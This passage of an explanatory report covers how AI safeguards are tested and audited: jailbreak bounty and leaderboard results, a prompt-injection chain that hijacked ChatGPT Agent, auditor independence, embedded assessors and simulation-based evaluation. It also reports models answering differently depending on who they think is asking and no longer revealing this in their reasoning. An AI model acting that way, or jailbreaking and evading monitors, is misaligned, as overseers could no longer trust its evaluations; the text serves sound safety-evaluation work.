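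The clearest improvement is the lower cost. The 3.5 in the table is relative to the cost of the first version's classifiers, not the cost of running Claude, so it can't be compared directly with the 23.7% from 2025, which was relative to the cost of the model.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the final version were no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. If it were only as good as the third version, that chance would be 48%. The tests also differed, because the researchers replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards for the last two versions, and the versions protected different Claude models.

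The number of vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts can fall even when the classifier is no better, for example if one participant writes a program that sends 50,000 poor attempts. Hours of skilled work would be a fairer measure, but researchers have to estimate them from usage logs or rely on what participants report.

The result also depends on who takes part. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

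### Outside participants and independent auditors

The people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers were outsiders, but the studies were not independent audits. Anthropic selected the participants, wrote the questions, set the pass mark, built the grader and reported the results.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that 16 researchers in OpenAI's red-teaming network, all with PhDs relevant to biosafety, submitted 110 attacks on it. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum has a separate category, "supplementation", for outside experts who add knowledge or capacity to a developer's own testing.

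Programmes that bring in many people with different ideas can find more flaws than a small audit team. In an independent audit, though, the auditor chooses the methods and decides whether the results meet the stated criteria. It also matters who pays the auditor and who controls publication.

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four companies' models under the same conditions, as described in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks per model. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and experts guided the other 500. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biological weapons or cybersecurity.

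| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the large gap between the two pairs. For the two models that were not jailbroken, the 3/*n* rule puts the success rate of similar attacks below 0.2%. That bound covers only combinations of known techniques, which the developers may have trained their safeguards to block. FAR.AI describes the set of attacks as basic, and a skilled team that invents new ones might still succeed. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the AI Security Institute's red team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

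The results also apply to each model together with its safeguards, so they don't show whether Claude Fable 5 resisted the attacks because of its classifiers or its refusal training. FAR.AI published the results itself, and it has some connection to at least one of the four developers, since Cunningham and colleagues thank it for attacking versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

### ChatGPT Agent and the timing of an audit

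In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested the security of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI had early access, which helped its team understand how the system was built. The team then attacked the released product and found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using for a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

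The two flaws seemed harmless at first because other security measures blocked attempts to exploit them. OpenAI says CAISI initially thought so, while CyberScoop says OpenAI's engineers did. CAISI then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through the material it reads, and the combined attack worked about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Testers who checked the safeguards one at a time might have passed them all, because the attack crossed from ordinary software into the AI system. CAISI's team included specialists in both. The published details come from OpenAI, and NIST, the US standards agency, refers readers to the company's account.

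The case supports giving auditors access both before and after release. Early access familiarised the team with the system, but the vulnerabilities were found in the released product, which customers were already using. If auditors test only before release, they may miss flaws in the final configuration, and the version they see may change before customers get it. Testing only after release exposes customers to any flaw until somebody finds it.

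The AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August. OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed and its monitors' written reasoning. It also switched off selected safeguards so that the testers could examine individual parts. The teams met about weekly, and the Institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some reports covered gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful content through without triggering moderation. The testers found these gaps by trying the complete product.

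OpenAI had also disabled account bans for the testers. Towards the end, the testers could develop a universal jailbreak only by using sophisticated techniques and setting off many alarms, so OpenAI expects that a real attacker would eventually have been banned. Testing without bans shows how strong the other safeguards are, but underestimates the effort needed to beat the whole system.

This kind of cooperation improves a safeguard but makes the final measurement harder to interpret. OpenAI used the Institute's jailbreaks both to strengthen its monitors and to measure the improvement. A good score on those jailbreaks shows that OpenAI fixed known problems. To estimate how the monitors would handle new attacks, someone would have to write attacks that OpenAI hadn't seen.

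Even a thorough audit goes out of date. The AI Security Institute's published approach to evaluations includes retesting a system after a significant change, such as a major model update or a new tool, and after outsiders discover new ways around safeguards.

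## Auditor independence, publication and follow-up

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published results from its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a notice about its independence. It had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post (METR, 2026). Readers can't tell whether OpenAI would have approved a less favourable post, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

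Two auditors could run identical tests on a classifier and still deserve different amounts of trust, so besides the test results, readers need to know who chose and paid the auditor, who set the scope, who could withhold results, and whether anyone checked the fixes.

### Who chooses, who pays and who sets the scope

Developers usually choose their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that payment never depend on the findings, but warns that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still fear losing the next contract over a bad report. In other industries, a client usually counts as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. AI auditors would struggle to stay below that. A firm whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get almost 17% from each.

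METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets free use of their models and access to unreleased ones. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. The arrangement ties METR to developers less closely than a fee would, but a developer can still end it at any time.

Many people qualified to audit AI companies own shares in them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes barring lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. People who recently left a developer could still work on a narrow technical task under someone else's lead.

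Developers also strongly influence how much auditors can examine. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ultimately got four days. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators that, like the EU's code of practice, often calls for at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

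Disclosing a developer's involvement in an evaluation at least lets readers discount the result. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to METR's past evaluations and marks which ones involved the developer. The evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were partnerships with the developers, while an evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models had no company involvement.

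### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | What it can reveal | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, or anything the company hides |
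| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked results and basic security failures | Problems in areas nobody sampled, or sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, such as hidden systems with their safeguards removed | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

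At level 1, auditors of a chatbot's classifier could switch it on and off and attack the system for a few weeks. They might report that they found no way to get pathogen instructions out of the system in that time. They would largely take the company's word for everything else, including how it trained the classifier.

At level 2, the auditors would rerun a sample of the developer's tests, read the records of the release decision and interview staff in several departments. They would also check that the model they tested is the one customers use. These checks could establish that the developer followed its release procedure. But the auditors would still assume that the samples were representative and that nobody was actively deceiving them.

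A level 3 auditor can examine any system or decision and follows the important ones as they happen. Someone other than the company must pay the auditor. Level 4 is designed for a company that may be trying to cheat, and includes unannounced inspections, tests for hardware tampering and several audit teams that share no dependencies. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests level 4 for verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

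The level indicates how sure the auditors are, so auditors at level 3 could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. When it appeared in January 2026, the top two levels were not yet feasible. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which would benefit from more demand for audits.

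It also warns against relying on audits of single components. An auditor may be right about a classifier and still give a misleading picture of the company, for example if staff use an internal version of the model without the classifier. It recommends that an audit's conclusion lapse automatically when the tested version or settings change.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table combines what the assessors have disclosed with OpenAI's statement, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

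| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six researchers for four months, with code, training data and earlier versions of agreed models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its monitors missed | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records |
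| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks, with selected models, the tests, their results and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Most of this work concerns whole models. METR's planned second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, would come closest to an audit of a safety component, but the two organisations had not yet agreed on its scope. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, a scope OpenAI acknowledged is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Transluce intends to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to look at how test results affect release decisions.

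Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than auditing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is its own researchers, who will use it to find and fix faults in training. That work is useful, but *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends keeping consulting and auditing strictly apart.

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. It will issue two reports, covering its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), outsiders may therefore find it hard to check how Apollo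 reached its conclusions.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo would need logs to establish this independently, and its access covers only agreed models and periods. If OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could say so publicly. OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

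Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Critics object that this falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' terms support much of the magazine's criticism. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

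Employees may also hesitate to speak to assessors. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face incident, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during a collaboration with outsiders. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, the dismissals may make others more careful about what they say.

The publication terms are still better than those for an earlier pilot. In that pilot, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions.

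### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedded evaluators first, on 12 September. Under the terms described in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it disliked it. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has a similar rule on unfavourable findings, so the main difference is how freely the evaluators can look around.

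Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose embedded staff are to have employee-like access. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and NPR found that neither firm's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest. OpenAI chose specialist research groups but gave them narrower access. Accenture may see more of what happens inside Anthropic, but readers have more reason to wonder whether it would publish something damaging.

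Anthropic also works with METR. Along with Google, Meta and OpenAI, it took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR says it had more non-public information and more editorial independence for this report than in earlier projects. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic has given METR's researchers employee-level access, but only in a passing remark in an article about OpenAI.

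### Who checks the repair

An audit improves safety only if the developer fixes what the auditor found and the fix works. Often, nobody independently verifies the developer's claims about either. In the summer pilot, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. After the AI Security Institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the Institute couldn't properly test the final configuration.

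The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for such follow-up. The study collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, and classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible hazard. Of these, 179 met its predefined criteria for significant risk. Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of those 179 (86%).

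Many repairs may be missing from the study's count, which includes a response only if the company publicly documents a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributes it to the finding. A developer may have good reason not to publish a fix, since a detailed notice could help attackers. It may also fix a flaw in a general update without crediting whoever reported it.

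So the 86% doesn't show what share of the dangers developers ignored. If they had quietly repaired half of the 154, 43% of the 179 would remain unrepaired. For that share to be below 10%, they would need to have quietly repaired more than 88% of the 154. The other 25 may not be fixed either, because a company can announce a measure that doesn't work.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a safeguard gains little from a secret repair, because they cannot check it. A developer could avoid this problem by letting the original evaluator rerun the attack and publish only whether it still works.

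Governments rarely filled the gap. The researchers found that policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings and took binding action in only one case. Stephen Casper, the first author, had already argued for deeper auditor access and contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so he isn't neutral. But critics could accept the counts and still question how the study defines a response.

### What the law requires

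The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, which suggests that signatories can count narrow assessments towards their commitments.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that under the law, companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and government bodies have powers to check their claims. Companies must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois measure, SB 315, also provides for outside audits of large developers.

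Two other California bills concern auditors. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. This could lead certifiers to compete for clients by being lenient. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

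In the European Union, the provider of a high-risk system has to carry out a conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Whether this involves an outside body depends on the use:

- **Biometric systems**, such as remote face recognition, need an outside "notified body" unless the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications.
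- **Other uses on the Act's high-risk list**, including hiring, education and credit scoring, need only the provider's own assessment.
- **AI in regulated products**, such as medical devices, follows the rules for that product, which often call for a notified body.

A classifier in a general-purpose chatbot will usually fall outside all three groups. According to NPR, using outside evaluators for large general-purpose models is recommended under the Act but not required.

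### New York City's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using covered automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify job applicants. An auditor doesn't count as independent if it helped build or use the tool or has a direct financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

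The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish these ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it sets no minimum. A tool with a ratio of 0.30 can be lawful under it, though the employer may still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

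For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers' websites and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. It's impossible to say how many of the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and outsiders can't see how much weight a manager gives to a score.

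Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for it. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline didn't reach the right office.

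Frontier AI developers are far fewer and easier to identify than employers that use hiring software, so a law covering them should be easier to enforce. But it could fail in the same way if developers decide whether they are covered, or if nobody with the necessary skills checks their reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the American board that oversees auditors of public companies.

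### Whether auditors can keep pace

Outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, who expects this to get worse. The amount of material they must review is also growing. METR and Redwood's investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their warning that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

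Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors given a million documents can do no more than auditors given none, and that they mainly need to talk to people. He wants audit teams to include a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would take many scarce experts. But he worries that auditors with a desk and a badge at the company will befriend the staff and find it harder to criticise them.

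The models are becoming harder to test, too. Transluce found in August 2026 that some models behave slightly differently depending on who they think is asking, and that they tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that outsiders may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control without access to models' internals.

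Others are more hopeful. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluations are still among the best available evidence about AI models' safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood doubts that results carry over well to new settings, but thinks there is now strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests dividing audit work by how quickly the subject changes. Auditors could review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they occur, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily. For a classifier, a program could rerun known attacks after every update, but skilled people would still have to invent new ones.

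Auditors fall behind partly because developers decide when to release. If a developer allows four business days for an audit that takes 20, the audit will finish too late, but it would be fast enough if the release had to wait for the result.

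## Comparing the methods and combining their evidence

A developer that gives outside auditors only four days is relying mostly on its own tests. The risk depends on what the auditors could have found that those tests could not reveal. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Question it answers | Realism | Control over conditions | Power against rare failures | Cost | Risk to others | Typical false reassurance |
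|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed cases | Does the component handle the failures we thought of? | Low to moderate | High | Good for known kinds only | Low | Almost none | A perfect score on a list that lacks the real attack |
| Replay | How would it have treated recent users? | High for ordinary use | Moderate | Poor without millions of records | Low once recordings exist | Loss of privacy | Few misses among cases the old component had already caught |
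| Technical sandbox | Does it work when connected to the real system? | High for software, low for people | High | Good for faults that testers can cause on purpose | Moderate to high | Low unless something escapes | A clean run under light load |
| Shadow mode | How often does it raise false alarms on live traffic? | High | Low | Poor for misses | Moderate, mostly reviewers' time | Loss of privacy | A quiet month from a component that has stopped working |
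| Limited release | How do people react to it? | Very high | Low | Poor | Moderate | Real harm to a few people | No incidents in a group too small to produce any |
| Independent audit | Can outsiders find what the developer missed? | Depends on access | Moderate | Good for attacks that skilled people can find | High | Leaked weaknesses | A narrow audit that readers take as approval of the whole system |

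A regulatory sandbox has no row because its evidence depends on which of these tests the agreed plan includes.

Methods that give testers more control are better at finding rare failures, while more realistic methods are better at measuring common failures. Suppose one live request in 100,000 is harmful. A developer would need about 300 million live requests to see 3,000 harmful ones, but a small team could write 3,000 in a few weeks. Live traffic is better for measuring false alarms, because ordinary users phrase requests in ways that testers wouldn't think of.

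A developer deciding what to test next should ask which uncertain number could still change the release decision. If replaying 100,000 requests has already measured the false alarm rate precisely enough, replaying another 100,000 will add little, while a week of attacks in Vietnamese might add much more if nobody has tried any.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

The most direct way to judge a test method is to compare its predictions with what happens. OpenAI did this with replayed conversations, and its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Developers could do the same with other methods. For example, they could use constructed cases to predict the false alarm rate, write down the prediction, and compare it with the actual rate in the first month of use.

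A developer can check forecasts against outcomes only for the components it releases. Suppose it tests ten classifiers and drops the four with the worst forecasts. If the method was wrong about those four, nobody will find out. The developer could run the rejected versions in shadow mode to learn their false alarm rates, but it still wouldn't have good figures for their misses.

### Paired tests in simulation and reality

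In a paired test, researchers run the same system on the same tasks in simulation and in reality. A well-developed example from robotics is SIMPLER, which Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They built simulated versions of two common robot set-ups and ran several control programs on both the simulated and real set-ups. Over about 1,500 trials, the two sets of results were strongly correlated.

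They focused on two differences between the simulation and the real rooms that affect how the robot behaves. They didn't try to copy the rooms exactly, because measuring the friction and centre of mass of every object would take too long. To make the simulated arm move correctly, they replayed recorded commands and adjusted the stiffness and damping of its joints until it followed the real arm's path. To make the scene look right, they put images of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied surface textures from photographs.

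The aim was to rank control programs correctly, so that a researcher could tell which of two was better without a real robot. Pearson's correlation, the usual measure, is imperfect for this. It penalises a simulator that gets the order right but doesn't have a straight-line relationship with reality, and it swings widely when all the programs perform about equally well. Li, Hsu and colleagues therefore added a measure called mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

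MMRV = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (|*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| if the simulator puts *i* and *j* in the wrong order, otherwise 0)

*N* is the number of programs and *R* is a program's real success rate. The measure takes each program's worst ranking mistake, weights it by the real difference in performance, and averages the results. Here is an invented example with two simulators.

| Program | Real success rate | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
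|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 75% | 65% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 20% | 35% |

Each simulator puts one pair in the wrong order, so an ordinary rank correlation gives both the same score. But simulator 1 swaps A and B, which are almost equally good, so its MMRV is 0.03. Simulator 2 ranks C above B, although C is much worse, so its MMRV is 0.30.

A simulator with an MMRV of zero can still be inadequate for a gate with a fixed pass mark. Suppose two classifiers miss 0.5% and 0.9% of attacks in simulation, but 2% and 3.6% once connected to the real system. The simulator ranks them correctly, yet both would pass a 1% limit in simulation and fail it in use. The evidence also covers only the tasks in the study. Singh and colleagues point out that a SIMPLER comparison doesn't show whether a robot is safe around people or under attack.

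Testers of a software monitor can use paired tests when they move from simulation to the sandbox. If they send the same 1,000 forbidden actions through both, the monitor might miss 10 in simulation and 30 in the sandbox. If it missed 5 actions in both, then it missed 5 only in simulation and 25 only in the sandbox. The testers should read those 30 disagreements individually, because they can reveal what differs between the environments. If the two environments were equivalent, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 3,000 times.

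Testers should compare an agent's steps as well as its results. Qi and colleagues recommend measuring both, including how often an agent breaks a constraint along the way. An agent might delete the right file in both environments but ask for permission only in the simulation, and comparing only the final files would miss the difference.

### The weakest necessary evidence

Averaging results from several methods would be a mistake, because simulated runs, however many succeed, don't test whether an agent's permissions work on real accounts. Singh and colleagues instead grade the evidence on fifteen dimensions, which the table groups by purpose.

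| Purpose | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Matching the deployment | Sensing and surroundings, timing, networks, machinery and physical processes, use of the real software or devices, measured agreement between test and field |
| Varying the conditions | Control over scenarios, injection of attacks and faults |
| Seeing and repeating what happened | Observability, reproducibility, scenarios that carry over to other tools, capacity to run enough trials |
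| Limiting harm during the test | Containment |
| Letting others check the work | Openness to audit, governance records |

Each dimension gets a grade of strong, moderate, weak or absent for a particular claim. Assessors can also record "unclear", which counts as absent when they decide what the evidence supports. The combined grade for a claim *D* is:

*L*(*D*) = the lowest grade among the dimensions that *D* needs

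A claim needs evidence on a dimension if a failure on that dimension alone would invalidate the argument. For example, a robot's collision monitor needs evidence about machinery, but a text classifier doesn't.

One example in the paper is driving software tested in CARLA, a driving simulator. The testers have strong control over the scenarios, and the simulated sensors are moderately realistic. But nobody has measured timing on the car's hardware or compared the results with real driving, so both of those dimensions are weak, and so is the claim that the software is safe in a city. A narrower claim, that the software handled the recorded simulated drives, could be strong.

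Testing on real equipment doesn't always show that a component will work elsewhere. For an attack detector tested at SWaT, a water-treatment testbed with real controllers, the records, containment and network realism are all strong. But a different water plant has its own layout and gives attackers other ways in, so the test is only weak evidence that the detector would protect that plant.

The rule is useful for planning because it identifies which evidence limits the claim's grade. If timing is the weakest dimension, running ten times as many simulations will not raise the grade. If timing and attack coverage are both weak, the developer has to improve both. A dishonest developer gains nothing by exaggerating a grade that isn't the lowest, but might benefit from leaving a necessary dimension off the list. Singh and colleagues therefore ask for written reasons for the choice of dimensions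 and say that nobody may drop one because its grade is inconvenient.

A developer can also change the design so that the safety claim depends on something easier to test. If a separate device limits a robot arm's force, the safety argument may no longer depend on the arm's vision software. The developer then needs evidence that the device works, including that it acts in time. If the device uses the same camera as the vision software, the argument still depends on that camera.

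The main objection is that the result can depend on one person's judgment of one grade. If two assessors agree on every dimension except timing, which one calls weak and the other moderate, they could give the claim different overall grades. Singh and colleagues assigned the grades in their examples themselves, and they report no new experiments. The rule also gives the same result for a claim with one weak dimension as for a claim with ten, though the second needs far more work, so there is good reason to publish all the grades alongside the minimum, as Singh and colleagues do. They also say that the grade is not a probability of safety, and that even a claim with only strong grades may fail because of how the parts interact.

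### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

A developer can't tell from a grade of "moderate" whether a safeguard that takes 30 hours to defeat is good enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests a way to find out, based on the example safety case that Clymer and colleagues published in May 2025. The example concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and covers several safeguards at once, including refusal training, classifiers and account bans.

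The developer first measures how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards:

1. A red team tries to get answers to harmful requests that represent the steps towards the harm, and the developer plots each person's successes against the time spent.
2. The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test they keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their score whenever they would have been banned. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.
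3. The developer combines the results into one curve and extends it beyond the time that the testers had.

The next step converts this time into risk:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long would-be attackers keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. Safeguards reduce the risk by making each step take longer, so more people give up before they succeed. The developer calculates the risk with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

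As a simplified example, suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and each has a 1% chance of success if it lasts long enough and no chance otherwise.

| Situation | Time needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 days | 2% | 0.004 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 days | 30% | 0.060 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 150 days | 5% | 0.010 |

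The assistant adds 0.056 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.006 with them. If the developer's limit is 0.01, the safeguards are sufficient.

The safety case also covers the period after release. The red team keeps looking for new jailbreaks, and if the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they tested it in a simulation where the safeguards suddenly stopped working. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because attackers still needed time to complete their projects.

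The chief weakness is that some of the numbers are guesses. In the invented example, if 10% of attempts rather than 5% last 150 days, the added risk rises to 0.016 and the assistant fails. More red-teaming wouldn't settle this, because the uncertainty is about how persistent attackers are. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain parameters. They accept that some of its assumptions are false and suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would produce constant false alarms.

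The method also doesn't suit every harm. If an attacker needs only a few answers, or can cause the damage within days, a one-month response is too slow. It works best for long projects such as building a biological weapon. Even for these projects, it is more reliable for comparing two sets of safeguards than for showing that the risk is below a particular number, as is also true of a replay forecast.

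### Different tests for different questions

Vehicle regulators also have to combine simulations, road tests and audits, and they use each for the questions it can help answer. On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to support their case. They must also have an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles after release.

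The UN approach is known as multi-pillar validation. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the car industry standards body ASAM, explains that some questions need a combination of pillars.

| Question | Pillars |
|---|---|
| Are the results trustworthy? | Simulation, track tests and road tests |
| Are the testing tools good enough? | Audit, testing and monitoring in use |
| Do the tests cover the hazardous situations? | Audit and a catalogue of scenarios |
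| Has the manufacturer looked hard enough for unknown hazards? | Road tests, monitoring in use and the catalogue |

To test how a car responds to a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, a manufacturer could vary the speed, distance and weather thousands of times in simulation, then repeat a few dozen versions on a track with a dummy. The track tests would show whether the simulated braking distances were right. Road tests might reveal a case missing from the scenario catalogue, such as a pedestrian carrying a large mirror. An auditor would check whether the manufacturer had a reliable way of adding such cases.

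A document from the French transport ministry's DGITM (2025) describes how the UN work matches families of scenarios to these methods. It also mentions about ten "essential" scenarios that tests would have to include for every type of automated vehicle. AI developers have no such agreed list for safety classifiers, and even a short one would make their results easier to compare.

The UN rules also require a safety case. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January 2026 draft asked for claims, arguments and evidence, and for proof that the simulation tools, track tests and road tests were credible. Manufacturers that rely on a simulator must therefore show that its results match reality. Unlike the example from Clymer and colleagues, the UN approach doesn't reduce the argument to a single estimate of risk.

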